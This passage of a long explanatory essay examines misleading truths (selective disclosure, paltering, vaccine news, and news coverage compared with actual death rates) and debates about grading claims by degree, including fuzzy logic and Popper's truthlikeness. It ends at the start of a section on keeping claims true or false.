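Players disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so part of the prediction came true. But disclosure remained far from complete, because many guessers were not sceptical enough about a blank report. The players who withheld their numbers expected this: their stated beliefs about how guessers would react were accurate on average, and those who expected more generous guesses withheld more. Withholding was therefore a reasonable response to a gullible audience, not the result of players misunderstanding the guessers.

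The weakness appeared when guessers did not get repeated feedback. Shoppers probably have it too, because they rarely learn what a company left off a label. The guessers also had an easier task. They knew that a number existed, that the other player had seen it and that he wanted a high guess, while a shopper may never think of the question that a label doesn't answer. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company withholds information.

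### Answering with something else that is true

A seller's silence can make a buyer suspicious, so it is often safer for the seller to say something true but misleading. In January 1998, the television interviewer Jim Lehrer asked President Clinton about Monica Lewinsky, and Clinton answered, "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense was accurate, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one.

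*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses "paltering" to mean actively using true statements to create a false impression, as distinct from lying or passively failing to correct a mistake. If a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems, and it has twice failed to start, the owner would be lying if he said "never" and paltering if he said that it started first time last week at minus 5 degrees. Both answers are deceptive under the traditional definition of deception.

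Rogers and colleagues asked 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School about their own habits. In at least some of their negotiations, 52% said they paltered (used true statements to mislead), 57% said they let false beliefs stand and 21% said they told outright lies. 32% of them thought they were being honest when they paltered, but only 5% thought so about lying.

Readers may want to treat this survey with some caution because one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors say she was involved in collecting data for the executives' survey but not for the paper's other studies, and the fourth says he doesn't know. Todd Rogers says he has posted the survey data online.

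In another study, Rogers and colleagues told 550 people to imagine selling the car that wouldn't start, with a $1 bonus for making the sale. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance of the bonus. Half of the participants could instead lie, which gave them an 80% chance, and 55% did. The other half could instead palter, which gave them only a 60% chance, and 71% did. People were more willing to mislead when they could do it with a true statement, even for a smaller chance of the bonus. However, no participant had to choose between paltering and lying, and there was no real buyer to feel bad about.

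In a face-to-face experiment, eighty students played landowners, and each negotiated with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing. The sellers asked whether the buyer planned to develop it commercially, which he did. Depending on the condition, he admitted it, falsely said he would build housing, or replied, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

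| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price they would accept, on average | Buyer's honesty, once sellers knew the plan (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The true sentence misled nearly everybody and lowered the price that sellers would accept by about $7 million. The deal price was the average of the seller's and buyer's figures, so the buyer saved about half that amount. When the researchers revealed the plan, sellers lost trust in both the palterer and the liar, and their willingness to deal with each again fell by almost the same amount.

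Rogers and colleagues describe the effects of paltering and lying as similar, which fits these results, but an experiment with 80 people can't show that the effects are equal. The data don't rule out that lying lowered the sellers' lowest price by nearly $4 million more than paltering did. The researchers also claim in their abstract that paltering makes a failed deal more likely. This experiment doesn't support that, since the buyer always offered $60 million and the three sellers who held out for more had all heard the truth.

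In an online version, 155 participants rated how unethical each answer was out of 7, giving the palter 4.3, the lie 4.6 and an honest answer 3.2. Further studies found that palterers judged themselves more kindly than their targets did, and that people thought worse of a palter when it answered a direct question. Someone who palters may therefore feel honest and be surprised by the other person's anger. But the other person has to discover the palter to be angry about it, and while the researchers gave every seller an envelope containing the truth, real buyers don't usually reveal it.

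### Accurate stories about vaccines

True statements can mislead many people even when no one is selling anything. In January 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that health officials were investigating. The story was true, and people on Facebook saw it about 55 million times.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, estimated how stories like this affected Americans' willingness to get vaccinated. They first ran experiments in which they showed 18,725 people vaccine stories and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. Seeing one false vaccine story lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points. But a story's effect depended less on whether it was false than on whether it suggested that the vaccine was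 dangerous.

They then used crowd ratings and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of 13,206 links about vaccines that were popular on Facebook in early 2021, and combined each prediction with that link's views.

| | Stories that fact-checkers flagged | Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in vaccination intentions per US Facebook user | 0.05 points | 2.28 points |

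Flagged stories did more damage per view than unflagged ones, but they got only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links. The *Tribune*'s story alone got about six times as many. Because unflagged stories were seen so much more often, they had an estimated 46 times the effect of flagged ones.

Fact-checkers look at only a small fraction of what people post, so some of the unflagged stories must have contained errors, and the figure of 46 overstates the effect of accurate reporting. The estimates also rely on what people said they intended to do after seeing a story in a survey, and adding up effects over many views assumes that a tenth alarming headline still has some effect. The numbers cover links but not photos, videos or comments. Still, the gap is so wide that accurate, or at least unflagged, stories would probably have had a much larger total effect than flagged ones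 even if the estimate were several times too high.

There were so many true stories to tell because many deaths follow an injection by coincidence. Suppose 10 million middle-aged people get an injection of salt water, and 1 in 250 people of that age die each year. About 1,500 of them (10,000,000 / 250 / 26) will die of something in the two weeks after the injection. A newspaper could run an accurate story about a different one every day for four years. These deaths correspond to the tails in Davis's coin example, and they are easy to find.

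The story leaves out how many people of that age would have died in those two weeks anyway. Without that number, readers can't judge whether deaths are more common after vaccination, and they will naturally connect the death to the vaccine because the story mentions them together.

### Coverage and causes of death

A speaker can leave nothing out and still give some truths far too much weight. Davis illustrates this with an imaginary society of two factions, the Blues and the Greens, where nine facts bear on some decision. Three seem to help the Blues, three seem to help the Greens, and three help neither. In Green cities, anyone who mentions more than one Blue-friendly fact for every three Green-friendly ones gets into trouble.

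Green partisans report six of the nine facts and leave out the three Blue-friendly ones. Honest people in the same city report the same six and add one Blue-friendly fact each. They don't all choose the same one, so every fact gets reported, but people hear each Blue-friendly fact only a third as often as each of the other six. Davis measures the quality of the resulting discussion by its entropy, which is highest when all nine facts get equal attention. The honest people score 3.03 and the partisans 2.58, out of a maximum of 3.17.

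That makes the distortion look small, perhaps smaller than it is. Entropy measures how evenly people spread their attention and ignores which way it leans, so a city that never heard the three neutral facts would also score 2.58, though nothing would have tilted its view. A visitor to the honest people who counted mentions would hear three in the Greens' favour for every one in the Blues'. (Davis himself asks readers to be suspicious of his made-up assumptions.)

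News coverage of deaths is a real example. *Does the News Reflect What We Die From?*, by Hannah Ritchie and colleagues at Our World in Data (2025), compares what killed Americans in 2023 with what the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News wrote about. It covers 15 causes of death, including the most common ones, homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage, though terrorism killed 16 people. Homicide's share of the coverage was about 43 times its share of the deaths, so each homicide got roughly 340 times as much coverage as each death from heart disease or cancer. The three outlets divided their coverage in very similar ways, despite their large political differences.

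Counts like these are crude. A report of a murder trial adds to the total for homicide although it isn't about the risk of being murdered, and a recipe column may help readers avoid heart disease without mentioning it. Three large national outlets also don't represent everything people read or watch. But no plausible correction for these problems would close a gap that large.

The gap is less clearly a fault, because calling it "43 times too much" assumes that coverage should be proportional to the number of deaths. Here are three dangers in an imaginary city, with made-up numbers.

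| | Heart disease | Road crashes | A faulty new boiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths this year | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Years of life lost per death | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Increase in deaths since last year | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths that one more story would prevent | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A newspaper that divided its space by deaths would give heart disease 90% and the boiler 1%. If it went by years of life lost, heart disease would get 69%, crashes 28% and the boiler 3%. The boiler would get half the space if the newspaper went by what has changed since last year, and 60% if it went only by what readers could do with the information, because they have heard about heart disease many times and can switch the boiler off today.

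Usefulness seems the best of these standards for a newspaper that wants to help its readers. But it would not justify the actual coverage of homicide and terrorism, since most readers can do very little about either. Coverage could help them vote on policing and wars, but for that they need to know how common the crimes are.

Readers are misled when they assume an editor chooses stories by a different standard from the one he uses. If they know that newspapers print what is unusual, they can take a murder on the front page as a sign that murder is rare, but if they treat the front page as a sample of what happens, they will get the risks badly wrong. So a mistake about proportion is much like the mistake about the ten heads.

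Older research suggests that many people get the risks wrong in this direction. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes did, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. Newspapers at the time had the same bias. That doesn't prove the newspapers caused the error, because editors and readers may both find murder more interesting than strokes.

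### Whether the media need falsehoods

In *The Media Very Rarely Lies* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that reporters, even at outlets with terrible reputations, hardly ever say specific things they know to be false. When they misinform people, he says, they do it by misinterpreting facts, leaving out context, and giving some events much more attention than others.

One of Alexander's examples comes from Infowars, a conspiracy site, which reported alarming numbers of miscarriages and stillbirths after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports existed in a US government database, but Infowars didn't explain that anyone can submit one, or that a report doesn't show that the vaccine caused anything. Alexander thinks respectable newspapers do the same sort of thing, if less often and less badly. He concludes that if most misinformation consists of true statements without the right context,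 people who want to suppress it can't just remove the false statements and leave everything else alone, as they imagine. Somebody has to decide which context is right, and that person will have opinions of his own.

The Facebook study supports his view of where most of the damage comes from, at least for one subject in one period. But he counts as lies only statements that reporters know to be false, so a writer who never checks can publish any number of false statements without lying. The Infowars headline blamed the vaccine for the miscarriages, a causal claim that the database could not support. This could equally be called missing context or an unsupported assertion.

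There are also clear counterexamples. After the 2020 US election, Fox News broadcast claims that the voting-machine company Dominion had rigged the result. A Delaware judge ruled in 2023 that the statements at issue were false, and messages disclosed in the case showed that some people at Fox had not believed the story. Fox settled for $787.5 million. A defender of Alexander can fairly answer that "very rarely" allows for exceptions, and that this one became famous partly because it was unusual.

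Such cases are rare, but the best reply is that they may be rare because people punish false statements. An outlet that prints one risks a lawsuit, a correction and the contempt of its competitors, while an outlet that gives a true story too much space risks almost nothing. If punishment is what keeps falsehoods rare, their rarity is no reason to stop punishing them. In the vaccine experiments the false stories did more harm per view, so a newspaper that felt free to print them could presumably have done a great deal of damage. Alexander could accept all this, since his main point is that a rule against false statements will miss most of what misleads people. He is right about that, but the rule is still worth having for the falsehoods it prevents.

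### Telling listeners what is missing

Davis recommends that people who can't report everything say how they chose what to report. As he puts it, "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". A company might write, "These are the three best of our eleven trials." An honest speaker can do this without being any less accurate, and the audience can correct for the selection.

Disclosing how you select what to say is difficult in other ways. A reader who commented on Davis's post tried it by listing the political subjects he generally avoids online, and noticed two problems. The list goes out of date whenever a new subject becomes touchy, and announcing that you don't discuss a subject just as it becomes touchy can cause the trouble you were trying to avoid. Speakers also have to know their own rule, and an editor who picks whatever feels important may have no idea what that rule is. Listeners,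 in turn, have to use the information. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the guessers knew exactly what the other player wanted, and many still inferred too little from his silence.

Including a denominator requires less effort from the listener. "Ten of the 20 flips came up heads" is a few words longer than "it came up heads ten times", but it removes the whole error because the listener also learns about the tails. The vaccine story would have been useful if it had included how many people had received the vaccine and how many of them would have died in two weeks without it. Somebody has to find those figures, and they may not exist on the day the story breaks.

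Speakers can also choose the denominator. An airline that compares its safety with that of cars looks much better per mile than per journey, because flights are long. If a drug raises a risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a writer can say that it doubles the risk or that it adds one case per 10,000 patients. Each version is true, and a careful writer gives both the starting risk and the change, even though this makes the sentence clumsier.

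Linking to the full record leaves the speaker the least room to hide anything. It is also the hardest to do, because someone has to prepare the record and keep it available, and medical or personnel files contain information that other people have a right to keep private. A patient with ten minutes can't use a few thousand pages of trial data. She has to rely on someone else to read them and tell her what matters, and that person will have to leave things out too. The benefit to her is mostly indirect, because when rivals and statisticians can check the record, a company that reports only its favorable results runs a real risk that someone will publish the rest.

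## The case for judging claims by degree

The *Chicago Tribune* accurately reported that a doctor died two weeks after a vaccination, so a fact-checker who can only rate claims "true" or "false" has to rate the report true. The same fact-checker has to rate a doctor's claim false if she says a drug helps 79 patients in 100 and the real figure is 80. People who want to grade claims by degree object that listeners need to know how good a guide a claim is, and they can't learn this from a rating of true or false.

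### What a graded claim looks like

The proposal has no standard wording. In a fairly full version, the speaker should say how far her claim holds, where it holds and how sure she is of it. The listener should judge how well the claim does on each of these points, instead of asking only whether it is true.

Suppose a newcomer asks how long the bus takes to reach the station, and a neighbour says, "It takes 20 minutes." Hardly any bus takes exactly 20 minutes, so her answer is wrong almost every day unless it is read loosely, and she hasn't said how much the time varies. She could make a graded claim instead: "On weekdays, nine buses in ten take between 17 and 26 minutes. On match days it can take an hour. I'm about 80% sure, because they may have changed the route."

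| Part | In the example | How to grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 17 to 26 minutes, nine times in ten | Time 100 weekday buses and count how many fall inside. If two ranges do equally well, the narrower one is better |
| Scope | Weekdays | See whether it covers the journeys the listener will make |
| Exceptions | Match days | Look at the slowest journeys and count how many the speaker warned about |
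| Confidence | 80% | Collect many claims she made with 80% confidence and see whether about 80% held up, or use a scoring rule |

Each part has its own unit, so nobody has to decide whether "It takes 20 minutes" is 0.7 true. The newcomer can also see that he should allow 26 minutes if he has a train to catch, and more on match days.

The graded version is much longer, though, and someone running for the bus would rather hear "20 minutes". A patient who heard a claim about pain relief with all four parts would still not learn about the bleeding that the doctor left out.

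### How wrong was the flat Earth?

In *The Relativity of Wrong*, the science writer Asimov (1989) responds to a student who told him that people in every century think they understand the universe and always turn out to be wrong. He argues that the ideas of a flat Earth and a spherical Earth are both mistaken, but that treating them as equally bad is a bigger mistake than either.

To compare them, he asks how far the Earth's surface curves away from a straight line over one mile.

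| Supposed shape | Curve over one mile | Size of the next correction |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 inches | About 8 inches |
| Sphere | 8 inches everywhere | Up to 0.027 inches |
| Sphere flattened at the poles | 7.973 to 8.027 inches, depending on the place | Millionths of an inch |

The Earth's rotation flattens it slightly, so its diameter is 12,755 kilometres at the equator and 12,711 from pole to pole, a difference of about a third of 1%. By this measure, the flat Earth is about 300 times as wrong as the sphere. The last correction came in 1958, when a satellite showed that the bulge is slightly larger south of the equator, making the Earth very faintly pear-shaped.

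The gap between a flat Earth and the real one is about eight inches over one mile, and it grows with the square of the distance. Over 100 miles it is about a mile and a quarter, so a flat map that works for a town won't work for an ocean. Asimov says that even a tiny error can be extremely important for this reason. He concludes that old theories are incomplete more than wrong and that corrections tend to get smaller, so nobody should expect scientists to announce next century that the Earth is a cube.

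The comparison works so well because curvature is a single number with an agreed unit. The flat-Earth theory is nearly right about curvature but far less accurate on other questions. As Asimov notes, it implies that the Earth either has an edge or goes on for ever, so it is completely wrong about whether a ship that keeps sailing west can get home.

Asimov also argues that a theory needing more than a small refinement would never have lasted. That seems too generous to old theories. For centuries, doctors blamed malaria on bad air from marshes, and draining the marshes did reduce the disease, because the mosquitoes that spread it breed there. The theory lasted because acting on it worked, even though it was wrong about the cause.

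### Models instead of sentences

The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes Asimov's reply in criticizing the idea that good reasoning means assigning credences to claims that are either true or false. He argues that truth itself comes in degrees, and that people should reason with models instead of separate sentences.

In support of degrees of truth, Ngo points to ordinary claims that are only partly true. Words like "large" and "happy" apply more or less well. "There's a shop 500 metres from my house" may be roughly true but not exactly true. Someone who says there is water in the fridge, meaning the water in the cells of an aubergine, is right in one sense but not in the sense that matters to a thirsty person. Ngo imagines a scale running from claims that are false in almost any sense to claims that are true in almost any sense. He allows that a single scale may be too simple for all these cases,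 and he doesn't claim to know what would make a claim 70% true instead of 60%.

Ngo uses "model" to mean a structure that represents some part of the world, as a sphere can represent the Earth. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and "Every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre" is exactly true. Together they imply that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the Earth's centre, which is clearly false because the Earth has mountains. Ngo therefore applies exact statements only to the model, where they are simply true of the sphere, and grades how well the whole sphere fits the Earth. It fits well enough for astronomy, but not for tasks that depend on terrain, such as choosing where to ski.

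The example may be less damaging to sentences than it looks. The distances from the centre to points on the surface differ by less than 0.5%, so the conclusion is about as good an approximation as the premise. It seems worse because "equally far" sounds exact, and stating a range would fix that.

Ngo has a stronger point about knowledge that is hard to put into sentences, such as a sense of what a friend is like. He also thinks claims should be graded on more than usefulness, because a theory that predicts many different things must have captured something about how the world is built. General relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, so it can't be completely true, but he thinks it would be absurd to call it false.

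A year later, Ngo regretted having started with degrees of truth. He called most formal accounts of them pretty useless and said his main point had been about models. He thinks people who reason with models can hardly avoid grading them, even if nobody yet knows how. Bayesian critics reply that ordinary credences can handle his examples. Machine learning has an exact grade for a model, its loss, which measures the model's errors on a set of data. But as Ngo says, the loss depends heavily on which data one uses, just as the flat-Earth model's grade depends on whether one asks about curvature or about sailing home.

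### True enough

The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends some accounts that everyone knows to be false. Scientists, for example, treat a planet as a single point, a population as infinite and a clock as an ideal pendulum. In *True Enough*, Elgin (2004) calls such accounts felicitous falsehoods. She argues that they help people understand the world because they share certain features with the facts and make those features easier to see.

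The usual formula for the time a pendulum takes to complete one full swing is 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* is the pendulum's length and *g* is the strength of gravity. It ignores friction and is exact only for swings too small to see. A real pendulum that swings 5 degrees to each side takes about 0.05% longer, so a clock built to the formula would lose about 40 seconds a day. But the formula immediately shows that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, and that the weight at the end makes no difference. A full description of a real clock would make both facts hard to see. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* says more generally that many real regularities show up only under idealising assumptions.

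In her later book, also called *True Enough*, Elgin opposes the view that people should accept only true claims. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she wants acceptance and understanding to replace belief and knowledge. Part of her argument is that philosophers already ask for enough justification rather than perfect justification, so she suggests that they could also ask for enough truth.

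Elgin doesn't propose a scale of truth, however. In replies to her critics, she says that literal truth has attractive features that approximate truths and felicitous falsehoods lack, and that philosophers shouldn't blur the distinction (Elgin 2021). An account also either is or isn't "true enough", though the verdict depends on the purpose. The pendulum formula is true enough for explaining why long pendulums are slow, but not for setting a station clock. Someone still has to specify the purpose and how large an error it allows.

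### When a contradiction is half true

Vague words provide a good argument for degrees of truth. A painkiller that works in 10 minutes is quick, and one extra minute never seems to turn a quick painkiller into a slow one. But repeating that reasoning a hundred times leads to the conclusion that a painkiller that takes 110 minutes is also quick. If "quick" is always either true or false of a painkiller, there must be an exact cutoff, perhaps 43 minutes, after which a painkiller no longer counts as quick.

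With degrees of truth, the truth of "It works quickly" can fall by 0.01 with every extra minute, from 1 at 10 minutes to 0 at 110. At 50 minutes, the claim is 0.6 true. Each step of the argument is then 0.99 true, which explains why it is convincing, but the small losses add up over a hundred steps and make the conclusion false.

Fuzzy logic sets out how to combine such numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* traces it to the theory of fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. If *p* and *q* are the degrees of truth of two sentences, the most familiar rules are:

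- "not *p*" has the degree 1 − *p*;
- "*p* and *q*" has the smaller of the two degrees;
- "*p* or *q*" has the larger.

If "It works quickly" is 0.6 true and "It is cheap" is 0.3 true, then "It works quickly and is cheap" is 0.3 true. When every sentence has a degree of 0 or 1, the rules give the same results as ordinary logic.

Contradictions are a problem for judging claims by degree, because they can come out partly true. The two halves of "It works quickly and it doesn't" are 0.6 and 0.4 true, and the whole sentence takes the smaller value, 0.4. At 60 minutes, "It works quickly" is 0.5 true, so the contradiction is half true, and so is the truism "Either it works quickly or it doesn't". Most people would want to rank those two sentences far apart.

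Logicians can avoid this by using a rule named after Jan Łukasiewicz, which gives "*p* and *q*" the degree *p* + *q* − 1, or 0 if that is negative. "It works quickly and it doesn't" then always gets 0. But if "It works quickly" is 0.6 true, "It works quickly and it works quickly" gets only 0.2. One reason to accept this result is that relying on a shaky premise twice may be worse than relying on it once, but "and" doesn't usually mean that.

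Another defence is that people don't always reject such contradictions. Van Tiel (2019), in *‘The case against fuzzy logic revisited’ revisited*, reports that people sometimes judge "The circle is big and not big" to be true of a borderline big circle. But even if we accept such answers, an experiment by Sauerland (2011), in *Vagueness in Language*, raises a problem. Participants rated "A and not A" as more true than "B and not A", although they rated A and B as equally true. No rule that calculates a sentence's degree of truth only from the degrees of its parts can produce that difference, because those degrees are the same in both sentences. Defenders of fuzzy logic can reply that people's reactions to such odd sentences may reveal little about what the words mean.

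The philosopher Kit Fine proposed an alternative in 1975, in which a vague sentence is true only if it is true on every way of making it precise. Some people might draw the line for "quick" at 45 minutes and others at 60. "It works quickly" is then neither true nor false of a painkiller that takes 50 minutes. But wherever the line is drawn, "It works quickly and it doesn't" is false and "Either it works quickly or it doesn't" is true.

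Fine's idea also suggests a scale that avoids half-true contradictions. If 60 people in 100 would call 50 minutes quick, a speaker can report that share, and presumably none of them would say that 50 minutes both is and isn't quick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such shares generally behave like probabilities. They follow the rules of fuzzy logic only if each person has a fixed level of scepticism, so that the least sceptical accept both a borderline sentence and its denial. A doctor can more easily replace "quickly" with "in about 50 minutes".

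### Popper's definition and why it fails

Claims that are precise but false, such as "There are nine planets in the solar system" when there are eight, must be graded by truthlikeness, which philosophers also call verisimilitude, rather than by degrees of truth.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that scientists make progress by refuting theories, and that even their best theories are probably false. But replacing one false theory with another is progress only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), Popper was the first to attempt a proper definition of this closeness.

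Karl Popper compared theories by everything that follows from them. Theory *A* is closer to the truth than theory *B* if *A* implies every truth that *B* implies, *B* implies every falsehood that *A* implies, and *A* does better on at least one count. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this intuitive definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another.

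Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails*, set out the proof, and a weather forecast makes it easier to follow. Suppose the whole truth is that tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy. Forecast *A* says "cold, rainy and windy", and forecast *B* says "cold, dry and still". *A* is surely closer. Suppose Popper's definition agreed because *A* implies a truth that *B* doesn't:

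1. The extra truth is "It will be rainy."
2. *A* is false, so it also implies some falsehood, such as "It will be cold."
3. *A* therefore implies "It will be rainy and cold", which is false.
4. *B* doesn't imply this, because if it did, it would also imply "It will be rainy."

So *A* has a falsehood that *B* lacks, and *A* fails the definition. *A* does avoid *B*'s false claim that it will be dry, but this doesn't help, because *B* also has a truth that *A* lacks, which is "If it's cold, it will be dry." Logicians count an "if" sentence as true whenever its first half is false, so this one is true, because it won't be cold. *B* implies it, since *B* says that it will be dry. *A* doesn't, because *A* says it will be cold, and the two together would imply that it will be dry, which *A* doesn't claim. The same steps work for any two false theories.

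Comparing theories only by their true consequences and ignoring the false ones, as Popper was tempted to do, makes progress far too easy, because adding a wild claim to a false theory could never make it worse. "There are nine planets, and they are all made of green cheese" implies every truth that "There are nine planets" implies and some more, so it would be at least as close to the truth.

### Counting mistakes about the weather

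The proof depends on counting sentences such as "If it's cold, it will be dry", which no forecaster would call a successful prediction. Some philosophers have tried to count only the relevant consequences. Tichý and Risto Hilpinen instead measured how closely each possibility resembles the actual world.

Three yes-or-no features give eight possible kinds of weather. Tichý suggested counting how many features each possibility gets wrong, which gives a ranking that Popper's definition couldn't. If the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, then "cold, rainy and windy" is 1 away from the truth, "cold, dry and windy" is 2 away, and "cold, dry and still" is 3 away.

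A vaguer forecast leaves several possibilities open, so it needs a rule for combining their distances. One rule is to average them. "It will be hot" leaves four possibilities, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 mistakes, which average 1. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 1.3 for this forecast, which seems to be an error.) Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed a different rule, which averages the smallest distance with the sum of all the distances. Including the sum gives a worse score to forecasts that leave many possibilities open.

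| Forecast | True? | Average distance | Niiniluoto's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hot, rainy and still | No | 1 | 1 |
| Hot | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Hot or dry | Yes | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Cold | No | 2 | 4.5 |
| Cold and dry | No | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cold, dry and still | No | 3 | 3 |

Both measures rank the false forecast "hot, rainy and still" above the true forecast "hot or dry". This seems right, because the first gets two things out of three correct and the second rules out very little. But the measures disagree about the lowest-ranked forecasts. Niiniluoto's measure ranks "cold, dry and still" above "cold" because the longer forecast leaves fewer possibilities open, even though it adds two more mistakes.

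The average has an odd feature of its own, which is that it can rate a vaguer true claim as closer to the truth than a more specific one. "Hot, dry or windy" and "hot or dry" are both true, and the first is vaguer, but its average distance is slightly smaller (1.43). Popper thought that the more specific of two true theories must be closer to the truth. An example about the number of planets gives some reason to doubt him. "There are 8 planets, or between 10 and 20" is true, and so is the more specific "There are 8, 19 or 20 planets." The more specific claim rules out only wrong answers, but they are the ones closer to 8, so its average distance from 8 is 7.7, compared with 6.4 for the vaguer claim.

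Forecasters don't know the truth in advance, but they can use these measures by averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives heat a probability of 0.9, rain 0.7 and wind 0.6, and treats them as independent. "Hot, rainy and windy" then has only a 38% chance of being completely right, but she expects it to contain 0.8 mistakes (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4). "Hot or dry" has a 93% chance of being true but is little help in planning a day out. Popper was right to distinguish being probably true from being close to the truth.

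### Renaming the weather

Miller then raised a problem with counting mistakes. Call the weather "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. People could describe every kind of weather with the words "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan" without losing any information. The true description, "hot, rainy and windy", becomes "hot, minnesotan and arizonan".

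| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The new words turn the best of the three forecasts into the worst. Logically, neither vocabulary is more basic than the other. We could call "minnesotan" a made-up combination of heat and rain, but someone who grew up with the new words could say the same of "rainy", since it means "hot and minnesotan, or cold and not minnesotan".

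Defenders have two main replies. One is that some properties are real divisions in nature and others aren't. Rain makes things wet, while being minnesotan doesn't seem to cause anything. This reply fits how scientists work, but it means nobody can estimate how close a theory is to the truth without first knowing which properties are real. Suppose all we learn is that it will rain. If rain is a real property, "cold, rainy and windy" must be closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", because they differ only about rain. If being minnesotan and being arizonan are the real properties, we can't say which is closer. Defenders can answer that experiments give evidence about which properties have effects, and that we can weight the possible measures by that evidence.

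Tichý replied that descriptions in the two vocabularies don't mean the same thing. In the old vocabulary, "hot, rainy and windy" is right next to "cold, rainy and windy", since only one feature changes. In the new one, the supposed translations of these descriptions differ in all three features. If a possibility's identity depends partly on which possibilities are next to it, at least one of the translations must be wrong. This removes the contradiction but has serious drawbacks. Physicists can write classical mechanics in terms of mass and position or of mass and momentum, and they usually treat these as versions of one theory, but on Tichý's view they might not be. Two groups could also study the same weather in their own vocabularies, and one would be close to the truth and the other far from it, with no common standard for judging which group had done better.

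Using only real properties doesn't solve the whole problem, because switching between units that both seem natural, such as minutes and miles per hour, can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the ten-mile bus journey took 20 minutes, and one passenger had guessed 15 and another 26. In minutes, the guess of 15 is closer, with an error of 5 instead of 6. But the three times correspond to speeds of 30, 40 and about 23 miles per hour, so in miles per hour the guess of 26 minutes is closer, with an error of about 7 instead of 10.

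### Grading without an agreed measure

When his definition of truthlikeness collapsed, Popper said that the idea didn't need a precise one, a reaction that Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) calls disappointing. Johansson (2016), in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, quotes a passage in which Popper says that he isn't offering a test for truthlikeness, just as there is no test for truth. He only wanted to be able to say that a theory may be false and still be a better approximation to the truth than Newton's, as Einstein said of his own theory of gravity.

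Popper's comparison of truthlikeness with truth helps him less than he hoped. We have no general test for whether a sentence is true, but we know well enough what it would take for "It will rain" to be true. People disagree about what a test of truthlikeness would be testing for. Popper's definition has also had little use in practice. Critical Rationalism's *Popper on verisimilitude* (2013) says its writer knows of nobody who has calculated truthlikeness for a theory that scientists were actually considering.

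Still, some comparisons don't depend on the choice of measure. If two guesses err in the same direction, the nearer one stays nearer in minutes, miles per hour or any other unit that keeps the order. A guess of 15 minutes is better than a guess of 12 on any of these scales, and a sphere is closer than a flat Earth to the true curvature however one measures it. Someone who has settled on a list of questions can also rank one account above another if it does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. Many pairs of accounts will remain unranked, because each does better on some question.

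A purpose can often settle the rest. The passenger who guessed 15 minutes may miss her train, while the one who guessed 26 waits on the platform for six minutes, so 26 was the better guess for catching trains, whatever the unit. A farmer with hay in the field is better off with "cold, rainy and windy" than with "cold, dry and still", because only the rainy forecast will make her cover the hay. Describing the weather in different terms doesn't change how much hay she loses. The odd vocabulary can be useful too. Someone whose house has a wind-driven cooling fan is comfortable when it is hot and windy or cold and still, so she wants to know whether the weather will be arizonan.

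But if a grade depends on a purpose, it can differ from person to person. The farmer and the owner of the fan may rank the same forecasts differently without either being mistaken, and a speaker who grades her own claims can choose a purpose for which they score well. The graded claim about the bus mostly avoids this problem, because it gives a range in minutes, a scope, the exceptions and a confidence, so each listener can decide what matters. No one can justify a single overall figure, such as labelling a newspaper article 74% true, without an agreed measure. Somebody has to decide which questions count and how heavily to weigh a mistake on each, and a reader who sees only the 74% can't tell what they decided.

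## The case for keeping claims true or false

A reader can't learn much from a label like "74% true", but "false" at least means that something the speaker said isn't so. People who want to keep claims true or false accept that speakers can be unsure and that measurements can be rough. They think degrees belong in the speaker's confidence or in the measurement, and that a claim people can simply check has uses that a graded one lacks.

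### Degrees of belief instead of degrees of truth

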